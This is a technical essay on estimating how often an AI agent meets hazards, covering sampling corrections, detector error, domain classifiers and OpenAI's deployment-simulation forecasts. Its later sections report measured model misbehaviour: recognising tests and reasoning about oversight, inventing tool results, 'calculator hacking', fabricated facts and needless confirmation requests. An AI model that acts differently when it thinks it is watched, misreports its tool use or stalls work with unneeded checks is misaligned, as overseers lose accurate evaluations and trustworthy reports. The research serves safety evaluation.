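The error averages 20%, but there is a 36% chance that the 5,000 labels outside the flagged group include no hazards. In that case the developer estimates about 800 hazards in total, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of only about 27, because it infers the error from the variation within each sample and the unflagged sample has none. By the rule of three, the unflagged sessions could still contain up to 594 hazards. Each hazard found among those 5,000 labels adds 198 to the estimate. Pinterest's system marks days on which a few heavily weighted violations dominate the result,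 and after an alert it sends the most influential ones to experts before anyone accepts the change as real.

The effective sample size in this example is about 5,100, compared with 10,000 for uniform sampling, even though the estimate is more precise than uniform sampling's. Effective sample size depends on how uneven the correction factors are, not on where the hazards lie, so a developer who chose the design with the largest value would choose uniform sampling.

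### Errors in the labels

At Pinterest's prices, a developer might consider having a language model label all the logs. The cost would be higher than Pinterest's, because an agent's session can be far longer than an image and its caption. A hazard detector cheap enough to run on every log would remove the sampling error but not the detector's own mistakes, which for rare events can cause a larger error than sampling.

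Let *r* be the detector's recall, the share of hazardous tasks that it flags, and *f* its false positive rate, the share of ordinary tasks that it flags by mistake. The share of all tasks that it flags is then:

flagged share = *r* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)

If 0.1% of tasks are hazardous, a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags almost 0.2% of tasks, nearly twice the true rate, because ordinary tasks far outnumber hazardous ones. At 90% recall, it flags 0.19%. Missing a third of hazards lowers the estimate by at most a third, but false positives can make the estimate many times too high if hazards are rare enough. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the instructions to their labelling model mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum.

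If the developer knows both error rates, solving the equation for *h* recovers the true rate:

*h* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the flags that would appear even with no hazards, then scales up the remainder to account for missed hazards. With the numbers above, it gives (0.0019 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%.

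The subtraction is risky when the two numbers are close. Suppose the developer measures the false positive rate on a test set full of near misses, such as deletions of temporary files, and gets 0.2% when the rate on real traffic is 0.1%. The corrected hazard rate is then slightly below zero, and software would normally report it as zero. This error of 0.1 percentage points gives the hazardous tasks, which the developer built to teach caution, an importance weight of zero, so they stop affecting the agent. If the developer had instead put the false positive rate at 0.05%, the corrected hazard rate would be about 0.16%, which is too high but still trains the cloud agent correctly.

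False positives are also rare, so measuring their rate well enough requires checking many tasks. If people check 5,000 ordinary tasks drawn at random from the logs, they can expect to find about five false positives, which gives an error of 45% in the estimated rate. The corrected hazard rate then has an error of about 50% and roughly a 3% chance of coming out at zero or below. If people check only 1,000 tasks and find no false positives, the true false positive rate could still be 0.3%, three times the hazard rate.

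Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The cloud agent's false positive rate is more than half the measured rate, so its developer would have to apply the correction. Pinterest estimates both error rates on items drawn the same way as the main sample, because a test set chosen for convenience can give wrong estimates.

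An easier remedy for false positives is to have people check the positives. In the example with 10,000 labels, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would mark about 365 of the labelled sessions in the flagged group and six in the unflagged group. About five of those six would be false. Each represents 198 sessions, so together they would add almost 1,000 nonexistent hazards to the estimate, but a person could read all six in an afternoon.

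The detector still misses some hazards. Dividing the count by the detector's recall corrects for this, but only if the recall figure is accurate for unflagged sessions, where hazards are so scarce that recall is hard to measure. Recall may well be lower there, because the detector is likely to miss hazards that were too subtle for the score to flag.

### Correcting many strata at once

A developer who gives each kind of hazard its own weight also has to allow for the detector confusing one kind with another. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) corrects for this with black box shift estimation. The method uses a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the detector gives each label to each true kind of task. The share of logged tasks with a given label is the sum, over all the true kinds, of each kind's share multiplied by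 how often that kind gets the label. This gives one equation per label and one unknown per kind, so the developer can solve for the true shares. With just two kinds, hazardous and ordinary, the solution is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Take the earlier case in which the cloud agent meets deletions of live data in 0.35% of tasks and private folders made public in 0.05%. Suppose the detector never flags ordinary tasks but gives each hazard the other's label 10% of the time. It then reports deletions at 0.32% and exposed folders at 0.08%. The error for folders is 60%, because a tenth of the common hazard is large compared with the whole of the rare one. The two equations are:

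0.9 × deletions + 0.1 × folders = 0.32%

0.1 × deletions + 0.9 × folders = 0.08%

Solving them returns 0.35% and 0.05%.

The method can also produce the importance weights directly, without anyone labelling the logs. The developer runs the detector on the training mix, where the true kind of each task is already known, and records how often each combination of true kind and label occurs. In the cloud agent's mix, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, 18% of tasks are hazardous and flagged, and 0.08% are ordinary and flagged. If the detector flags 0.19% of deployed tasks, the weights must satisfy:

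0.18 × (hazardous weight) + 0.0008 × (ordinary weight) = 0.0019

A matching equation covers the tasks that the detector doesn't flag. The two equations together give the correct weights of 0.005 and 1.249. With a million logs, the sampling error in the hazardous weight would be about 5%.

The shortcut relies on label shift, the assumption that each kind of task looks the same in training as in deployment. Lipton and colleagues took the idea from medical diagnosis. During an outbreak, more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, so a classifier's error rates for sick and healthy patients stay the same. The assumption is less convincing for staged hazards. If the detector catches 90% of staged production databases but only 60% of real ones, the estimated hazard rate is a third too low.

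Ordinary tasks may also set off the detector more often in deployment than in training, because real sessions contain half-finished scripts and oddly named folders. If the detector's false positive rate were 0.02% in training and 0.1% in deployment, the method would estimate the hazard rate at 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. The developer can avoid assuming that error rates are the same in both settings by measuring the confusion matrix on a labelled random sample of logs, but that sample would again contain few hazards.

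The method also requires a detector that gives each kind of task a different mixture of labels. The detector can be biased or inaccurate as long as the equations have a unique solution. If it gives the same mixture of labels to deletions of live data and deletions of test copies, more logs won't separate the two. Lipton and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error in the estimated weights. The limit shrinks with more training tasks and more logs, and grows as the detector gets worse at telling kinds apart. Even with a perfect detector, the limit is inversely proportional to the share of the rarest kind in the training data. Splitting a 20% hazardous share into 20 equal kinds would therefore raise the limit at least twentyfold.

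That limit applies to the absolute error in all the weights together. An error of 0.005 hardly matters for the ordinary weight of 1.249, but it could double the hazardous weight or reduce it to zero. An estimate can therefore satisfy a strict limit on overall error and still be useless for setting the hazardous weight.

### What Anthropic counted in a million tool calls

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy applies part of this approach to real agents. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' own software uses to access its models. Its model Claude read each call in context, including the preceding instructions and conversation, and estimated how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working, and whether there were any safeguards. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is also Claude's judgement. About 80% of calls came from agents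 that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

Sampling error is negligible. The 0.8% represents about 8,000 calls, so by the 1/√*k* rule its relative error is about 1%. Errors in Claude's labels could be much larger. If Claude wrongly marked 0.4% of reversible calls as irreversible, half of the published figure would be false positives. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but its staff could not read the customer traffic because of privacy rules. Those checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is probably too high.

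The sample also mixes tests with real use. The cluster of actions with the highest average risk, 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 10, consisted of adding software features that seemed legitimate but hid code for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters are security evaluations, but its labels don't separate those from production work. Even a small share of tests can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare hazard. If 1 in 1,000 tasks contained a real hazard and another 1 in 1,000 a staged one, the measured rate would be twice the rate that users face.

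Even with perfect labels, the share of irreversible actions would not be a hazard rate, because it leaves out dangerous actions that an agent could have taken but didn't. The figure for safeguards doesn't correct for this, because the published totals don't show how often irreversible actions lacked a safeguard. If safeguards were equally common for all actions, about 0.16% of calls would be both irreversible and unprotected. The true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%, depending on how often customers put safeguards on irreversible actions.

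Converting the rate per call into a rate per task also requires knowing how irreversible calls are spread across tasks. The earlier estimate that about a third of 50-call tasks would contain an irreversible call assumed that these calls occur independently. The share of tasks would be 40% if no task contained more than one, but only 1% if all the irreversible calls came from mailing agents that send 40 emails per task.

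Real tasks also differ in length, and sampling by call over-represents the long ones. A task with 100 calls is 20 times as likely to enter the sample as a task with five. The inverse-probability estimator could correct for this by dividing each sampled call's contribution by the number of calls in its task, but the API data lacks that number because Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into sessions.

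Anthropic analysed about 400,000 whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent, from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A developer could count how many sessions like these contain a hazard. A hazard found in 1 session in 1,000 would appear in about 400 sessions in a sample of that size, so the sampling error would be about 5% of the estimated rate. However, the rate would apply only to Claude Code, which is used mostly for software engineering.

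## Learning the weights with a domain classifier

A domain classifier learns to tell logged tasks from training tasks. It needs no hazard labels, because the developer already knows which set each task came from. Counting hazards requires someone to decide which logged tasks are hazardous, and if hazards are rare, mistaken labels can outnumber the real hazards. If a kind of task is common in training and rare in the logs, the classifier gives such a task a high probability of having come from training, and the developer converts that probability into a weight. Because every task gets its own weight, the developer doesn't have to sort hazards into strata beforehand.

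### From a probability to a weight

Let *p_D*(*x*) be the frequency of tasks with description *x* in deployment, and *p_T*(*x*) their frequency in the training mix. The developer wants the density ratio, *p_D*(*x*)/*p_T*(*x*). Suppose the classifier trains on a pool of *n_D* logged tasks and *n_T* training tasks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task with description *x* came from the logs is:

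*c*(*x*) = *n_D* *p_D*(*x*) / [*n_D* *p_D*(*x*) + *n_T* *p_T*(*x*)]

Dividing *c* by 1 − *c* cancels the denominator and leaves (*n_D*/*n_T*) × *p_D*(*x*)/*p_T*(*x*). Correcting for the sizes of the two samples then gives the weight:

weight = (*n_T*/*n_D*) × *c*/(1 − *c*)

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, derive this formula for cases such as a spam filter that trains on public collections of email and then sorts private mail. The developer never has to estimate how often each task occurs, which would be infeasible for long texts.

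If we pool 100,000 logs and 100,000 training tasks for the cloud agent, the pool contains 100 hazardous tasks from the logs and 20,000 from training. A classifier that can recognise hazardous tasks should therefore give each one about a 0.5% probability of coming from the logs, which yields the same weight as before, 0.005. For ordinary tasks, the correct probability is 55.5% and the weight is 1.249.

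In practice the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw random samples of logged tasks and training tasks, and put both in the same format.
2. Train a classifier to predict each task's source, with a loss that favours accurate probabilities, such as the logistic loss.
3. Check the probabilities on tasks held back from training. Among tasks with an output near 1%, about 1% should come from the logs.
4. Run the classifier on every training task and convert its output into a weight.
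5. Rescale the weights so that they average one over the training mix, as the true weights do, and inspect the largest.

Other methods estimate the weight directly. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues introduced KLIEP, which builds the weight from bell-shaped curves centred on deployment samples. It chooses the curves' heights to maximise the average logarithm of the weight over deployment samples, while keeping the average weight over training samples at one. In tests on nine benchmark datasets, with only 100 training examples each, KLIEP's weights lowered the average test error by 6% compared with no weighting, while weights from logistic regression raised it by 6%. Least-squares fitting instead minimises the squared error in the weight, which only requires solving a system of linear equations.

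Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, showed that KLIEP and least-squares fitting are also classifiers with unusual losses. The losses differ in which weights they estimate most carefully. Least squares penalizes an error of 0.005 equally for large and small weights, so doubling the hazardous weight from 0.005 to 0.01 barely changes its loss. By Menon and Ong's formula, the logistic loss emphasizes accuracy about 560 times as much near a weight of 0.005 as near 1.25. The logistic loss is therefore a better match for a training mix full of extra hazards, regardless of how it performs on other benchmarks.

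*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) is the nearest precedent in reinforcement learning. It describes a way to train an agent in one environment for use in another that responds differently to the same actions. Classifiers learn to distinguish single steps in the two environments, and the agent loses reward for steps that look typical of the training environment. This corrects for differences in how the environments respond, but not for differences in how often hazardous tasks arise.

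### What the classifier must know that the agent does not

The example above assumed that the classifier could recognise a hazardous task. Suppose instead that its input contains only what the agent sees, which is whether the warning cue is present. Per 100,000 tasks in each set, a perfect classifier would then give these weights:

| | Logs | Training mix | Weight | Hazardous share in deployment | Hazardous share in weighted training |
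|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 1,049 | 10,800 | 0.097 | 4.8% | 93% |
| No cue | 98,951 | 89,200 | 1.109 | 0.05% | 11% |

These weights are the exact density ratios, and they make the cue as rare in training as in deployment. But they don't distinguish hazardous tasks from ordinary ones, so the shares of hazardous tasks stay as they were in the raw mix, and the agent still learns to ask in every task.

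Lipton and colleagues object that using logistic regression to estimate the weights "lacks theoretical justification that the estimated weights are correct." Menon and Ong had partly answered this objection two years earlier by proving that minimising a standard classifier loss also minimises an average distance between the estimated density ratio and the true one. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the estimate should therefore approach the true ratio.

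Bickel and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that the right response to a given input is the same in training and deployment. But the right response to the cloud agent's cue depends on the hazard rate, so their proof doesn't establish that the density ratio of the inputs is the right weight. Lipton and colleagues illustrate label shift with a cough, which may be weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times but much stronger evidence in an epidemic. Under label shift, the weight depends on the kind of task, and the classifier's weight matches it only if the input shows which kind of task it is.

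The classifier therefore needs information that the agent lacks when it decides. For example, a company may keep an inventory of its live databases, and the rest of a session may show what a command affected. But the logs come from an earlier agent, so a classifier that reads the later steps may partly learn to tell the old agent from the new one.

### Ten examples in 100,000 logs

Suppose the hazard is rarer, at 1 task in 10,000, and still makes up 20% of the training mix. A sample of 100,000 logs contains about ten such tasks, compared with 20,000 in a training sample of the same size. The estimate for the whole hazardous region depends on those ten, so by the 1/√*k* rule its error is about 32% even if the classifier recognises all of them. A domain classifier therefore needs as many logged hazards as counting does, although nobody has to find them in the logs.

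Errors on these tasks also add very little to the classifier's loss, so training does little to correct them. If the classifier doubled the odds that these tasks came from the logs, its total loss would rise by about 3, out of roughly 124,000 for the whole pool. The usual measures against overfitting could easily cause an error of that size. The developer could add hazards to the pool by sampling riskier logs more often and correcting for each log's chance of selection, but that would again require a hazard score.

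Small errors in the probability *c* matter most when *c* is close to zero. Moving *c* from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the weight, whereas moving it from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the weight by only 4%. For the original cloud agent, with a hazard rate of 0.1%, the classifier's correct output on hazardous tasks is 0.5%. An output above 1.1% would make the agent ask needlessly.

Expected calibration error, the usual check, could miss this. It sorts the outputs into bands, measures the gap between predicted and actual shares in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by band size. Hazardous tasks make up about a tenth of the pool, so an error of 0.6 percentage points on all of them adds only 0.06 points to the average.

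A model can also lose its calibration when the data change. In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) took a model trained on one collection of handwritten digits and adapted it to another, where it was 70% accurate. Its stated confidence was badly off on the new digits, even after a standard correction, temperature scaling, using the old ones. A domain classifier that was well calibrated on last month's logs may therefore give wrong weights for this month's. Temperature scaling also adjusts every output with a single number, so it can't correct the hazardous region separately. A separate correction would need its own logged hazards, and holding back half of the logs would leave five hazards for training and five for checking.

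The developer can make the probabilities less extreme by using fewer training tasks. With 1,000 instead of 100,000, the pool would contain 200 hazardous training tasks and the same ten from the logs, and the correct output would rise to about 5%. The sampling error would be only slightly larger, because most of it comes from having just ten logged hazards.

A standard classifier gives no margin of error for its weights. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) describes a method that does, but in some tests with 20-dimensional data its intervals contained the true value too rarely. The intervals seldom put the ratio on the wrong side of one, but that is little help to a developer who deliberately added hazards and already knows that the hazards' weight is below one.

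### The density chasm

The classifier can also fail when deployment and training samples are too easy to tell apart. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are by averaging the natural logarithm of the density ratio over deployment samples, and is expressed in nats. At one nat, a typical deployment sample is about 2.7 times as likely in deployment as in training. At 20 nats, it is about 485 million times as likely.

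Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that classifiers typically estimate the density ratio accurately when the two distributions differ by less than about 20 nats, but are often severely wrong when they differ by more. They call this the density-chasm problem. When two sets barely overlap, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly even with a poor estimate of the ratio, so a better estimate hardly lowers its loss. In one of their tests, the model had the correct form and one unknown parameter, yet 10,000 samples gave an estimate far from the truth. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

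*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) explains the failure with two bell curves centred at *m* and −*m*. The correct classifier has a slope of 2*m*. But if every sample from one curve is positive and every sample from the other is negative, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so training pushes the slope towards infinity. Only a sample on the wrong side of zero can stop this, and the number of samples needed to get one grows exponentially with *m*².

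Adding hazards alone doesn't create a chasm. Raising the cloud agent's hazards from 0.1% to 20% of tasks separates deployment from training by only about 0.2 nats. Differences in presentation can separate them much more. A detail that appears in 50% of real tasks and 60% of simulated ones contributes about 0.02 nats. The contributions of independent details add up, so a thousand such details would contribute about 20 nats. An agent's trajectory, the full record of its actions and the tools' responses, can easily contain that many.

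### How simulated tasks give themselves away

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a model can recognise a test. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete trajectories and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. For every category of traditional evaluation, it classed 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. This held for public and private tests, and for both agent tasks and question answering.

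The model's written reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly ones where users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. The comparison is an imperfect match for agent training because the production conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded OpenAI's coding agent. The model may therefore sometimes have been distinguishing chat from coding rather than real use from tests.

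Even so, a domain classifier trained on raw trajectories would probably learn to detect signs of simulation rather than how often danger occurs. OpenAI only asked its model whether trajectories were simulated or real, whereas a domain classifier is trained to tell them apart.

Suppose a developer used a yes-or-no detector like OpenAI's as the domain classifier, and it flagged 99% of training tasks as tests. The flagged tasks would get a weight of 0.0538/0.99, or about 0.05, and the rest a weight of 0.9462/0.01, or about 95. The unflagged 1% of training tasks would then carry about 95% of the total weight, only because they looked real to the detector.

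The weight given to hazardous tasks depends on which parts of the mix are simulated. If the developer stages the hazardous tasks but takes the ordinary ones from real traffic, any mark of simulation also identifies a hazard. The logs contain no such marks, so the hazardous weight falls towards zero no matter how common real hazards are. If the developer stages both kinds of task in the same way, they carry the same marks, and the weights depend mainly on how convincing each simulation is.

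The agent may notice the marks too. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as scheming and cheating on tasks, GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in production. An agent could learn to be careful only when a task looks staged. Changing the weights on staged tasks would not fix that, but making the tasks more realistic might. OpenAI also tested simulated deployments, in which the model writes new responses to real conversations, and found that its rates on three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. More realistic tool simulation also narrows the gap for coding agents.

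A domain classifier that detects signs of staging is still useful as a test. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking label shift by applying the estimated weights to the training data, then comparing its average features with those of the deployment data. A developer could similarly check whether the classifier can still separate the weighted training tasks from the deployment logs. If it can, the staged tasks differ from real ones in more than frequency, and the features the classifier relies on show what to fix.

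### Bridging the gap

Rhodes and colleagues propose a remedy called telescoping. The developer creates a series of intermediate datasets that change gradually from one set into the other, and a classifier estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbours. Multiplying these ratios gives the ratio between the two original sets. With the same 10,000 samples on which a single classifier had failed, telescoping came very close to the right answer, and in other tests it accurately estimated gaps of more than 30 nats. For discrete data such as text, the developer builds an intermediate example by taking some parts from one set and the rest from the other. An agent's intermediate task might therefore combine a real user's request with a simulated file system, and a classifier could easily detect the mismatch.

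Each classifier in the chain trains only on its two neighbouring datasets, but all of them have to be accurate on the original training tasks. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this and found that it did no harm in their experiments. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) constructed a case where it does, using two narrow bell curves and three intermediate datasets. Every classifier was accurate on its own data, but the product of their estimates was wrong.

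Srivastava and colleagues instead train one multinomial classifier to distinguish examples from deployment, training and one or more auxiliary sets that overlap with both. The log density ratio is the classifier's score for deployment minus its score for training. On synthetic and real data, this method often gave markedly better estimates than telescoping, but it depends on finding suitable auxiliary sets. For an agent, real requests replayed with simulated tools might work, though this is a guess.

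Newer methods follow a continuous path between the two distributions. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.72 for its method on synthetic data with a gap of 40 nats, compared with 500 for an earlier method. Most path methods require computationally intensive numerical integration, which *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces with a one-step approximation.

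Choi and colleagues transform both sets with an invertible model before estimating the ratio. Because the transformation loses no information, the ratio stays the same. This improved their estimates, but Srivastava and colleagues found that the method worked poorly on their own problems. They point out that an invertible map can't bring the two distributions closer together.

Telescoping, multinomial classifiers, path methods and invertible maps all estimate the same density ratio, so none of them removes the effect of details that reveal a task is simulated. If a fake company name makes a staged task a million times less likely in deployment, the correct ratio is a million times smaller. That ratio is useless as a training weight, and a better estimator only estimates it more accurately.

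A developer can instead discard information that distinguishes the two sets. Pampari and Ermon run their classifier on an internal layer of a neural network trained to make the sets look alike, because weights vary more as the sets become less similar and can become infinite where training doesn't cover deployment. This approach is risky for hazards. Hazardous tasks are 200 times as common in the cloud agent's training mix as in its logs, so danger is one of the best clues to a task's source. Removing clues to the source may therefore remove information about danger along with the fake company names, leaving every task with a weight near one.

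Another option is to cap the weights. In *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) divide the deployment density by a weighted average of the deployment and training densities, with weights α and 1 − α. This relative ratio can't exceed 1/α. In *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, Xu, Wei and Ma (2025) set α to ½, which keeps the ratio between 0 and 2. With equal sample sizes, this ratio is 2*c*. They found that neural networks estimated the relative ratio much more reliably than the ordinary ratio when two bell curves moved apart.

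The relative ratio biases the weights. With α = ½, the cloud agent's hazardous weight becomes about 0.00995 and its ordinary weight about 1.11, which together imply a hazard rate of 0.2235%. The agent starts asking on the cue at a hazard rate of 0.2217%, so the relative ratio makes it ask needlessly even with no estimation error. The limit is also meant to control very large weights, whereas a developer who has added hazards to the mix mainly needs an accurate small one.

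### Classifying on chosen features

The most practical remedy is probably to choose the classifier's input by hand. The developer reduces each task to a few facts, such as which tool the agent can use, what permissions it has and whether the available actions are reversible, so fake names and exam-style wording no longer reach the classifier. A short list of features also eases a separate problem, which is that inputs with many dimensions make the ratio hard to estimate even when the two sets overlap. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this problem from the density chasm.

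Five tools, three levels of permission and two classes of reversibility give 30 possible combinations. If the classifier has a separate parameter for each, the weight for a combination is its share of the logs divided by its share of the training mix. This amounts to counting in strata, with the same 1/√*k* error, except that the developer counts combinations of facts instead of hazards. Software can read the tool and permissions from the logs, but reversibility usually takes judgement, which brings back the false positives the domain classifier was meant to avoid.

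A simpler classifier adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Even if the logs contain only two irreversible deletions with administrator rights, it can estimate a weight for them from all deletions, all irreversible actions and all sessions with those rights. This works only if the features' effects on the ratio multiply. If customers withhold administrator rights from agents that delete things, the combination will be rarer in deployment than the classifier estimates, and its weight will be too high.

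The features must also separate hazardous tasks from ordinary ones, for instance by recording whether a database is live. If live databases accounted for all the cloud agent's hazards, adding this feature would change the weights in the table to the correct 0.005 and 1.249, apart from sampling error.

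## Forecasting by replaying old traffic with the new model

Counting hazards in logs and training a domain classifier both measure how often an earlier agent met hazardous situations. The weights are for a new agent, whose hazard rate can differ even if users make the same requests. Suppose a user asks the cloud agent to free up disk space. The old agent deletes temporary files in the current folder. The new agent is more thorough, so it lists every storage volume in the account and finds the backups of a live database. If habits like this raised the hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, weights based on the old logs would train the new agent to ignore the warning cue, which would add about 3,500 units of loss per million tasks.

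The new agent's hazard rate is an average over requests:

hazard rate = sum over all requests of (the request's share of traffic) × (chance that the new agent meets a hazard while handling it)

Before releasing a new agent, the developer can estimate its chance of meeting a hazard by giving it user requests from old logs and recording what happens. OpenAI uses a similar method, deployment simulation, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

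### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues start with recent conversations between users and the current model. They pick user messages uniformly at random and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, calling this part the "prefix". The unreleased model then writes the next response in an environment as close as possible to the real product.

Next, an automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, finalise the grading instructions for each kind, and have another model grade the responses. The forecast for each kind is the share of responses that the grader flags for it. After release, they run the same grader on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

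The simulation covers one response per conversation, because adding turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. The sample consists of messages, so its rates are per response, and long conversations count for more than short ones.

These are forecasts of misbehaviour, which depends on both the hazard rate and the failure rate, and the two can move in opposite directions. If a new cloud agent met twice as many live databases but damaged half as large a share of them, the forecast would stay the same, even though the training weight for hazardous situations should double.

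To forecast hazards, the developer would have to change the grading instructions so that the grader judges whether the agent could have done serious harm, whatever it did. Grading the prefixes this way is the same as counting hazards in a random sample of logs, and finds only those that already exist when a request arrives. Grading the replays also finds hazards that the new agent runs into through its own actions. This probably adds little for a chat model, whose situation is almost entirely set by the conversation so far, but it could add much more for an agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies. OpenAI's published simulations grade only misbehaviour, so it is an inference that the method can be used to forecast hazards.

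### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out business, API and coding-agent traffic. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful influence on users, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. In the main test, the researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. They filed forecasts before the release, improved the simulation, filed new forecasts after the release, and only then looked at how GPT-5.4 had behaved.

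Two simpler methods served as baselines for the simulation. The first uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The company already used these to assess new models. The second assumes that every rate stays the same as in the previous release.

Over three successive releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the latter's six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe response to any of the challenging prompts, so the method predicted no change. With the dishonesty categories included, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large. But a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change this much. Across all 27 changes in disallowed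 content, the simulation predicted the direction of 20 and challenging prompts 16.

The sizes of the rates were harder to predict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across releases. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming the previous release's rates. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse. A test found no evidence of improvement (*p* = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A simulation adds errors of its own, so it helps most when the real change is larger than those errors.

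Four categories show how widely the results varied (rates are per 100,000 responses):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting fabricated facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate of this behavior was 21 times too low. Chance can't explain the error, because 200,000 replays would contain about 70 cases at the true rate but only about three at the forecast rate. The same error in a hazard rate could turn a true 2% into an estimate of 0.1%, and the cloud agent would then ignore the warning cue.

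### Shifted conversations and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulated environment doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in misbehaviour beyond sampling noise had to come from the simulated environment. To measure the effect of the change in conversations, they compared these replays with GPT-5.4's replays of GPT-5.2 conversations.

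The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replays with different software from the real product's, which they have since corrected. In some categories the two errors partly cancelled, so fixing only the environment could make those forecasts worse.

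The factor of 2.5 matters more for training weights. The model and environment were the same in both sets of replays, so this error reflects a change in the conversations. It is the closest the study comes to measuring how far hazard rates shift between releases. A shift of that size would take the cloud agent's hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.25%, past the 0.22% at which it should start asking. But this was the worst of 20 categories, and the study compared chat models with similar features. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method can handle a sudden change in a model's abilities.

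Rates also drifted while a single model was in use. The median variation within a release was larger than the median change between releases, though OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that variation. The researchers drew prefixes from the whole period of each release, and now think that the most recent conversations might have worked better. Using only recent conversations makes estimates for rare hazards less precise, however. By the 1/√*k* rule, a developer who keeps only the most recent 25% of the logs doubles the sampling error.

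### Replaying an agent's tasks

An agent's task is harder to replay than a chat because the result of each tool call depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools. They tested this by using GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4.

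To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, and the rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

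A simulation can get a near-even result and still misrepresent rare hazards. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 involves a live database, and the simulator replaces each of those databases with a harmless test copy. Even if the judge spotted every replacement, the share of simulated runs it mistook for real would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points, so the developer would see an excellent realism score and an estimated rate of zero for this hazard.

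Williams and colleagues note that the original record is also less useful when the new agent takes a different route from the old one. If the old agent never listed the account's storage volumes, the record doesn't show what was on them, and the simulator may have to make something up. The simulation is therefore likely to be least reliable for hazards that only the new agent would find. A developer could partly check this by comparing the made-up details with an inventory of the real systems.

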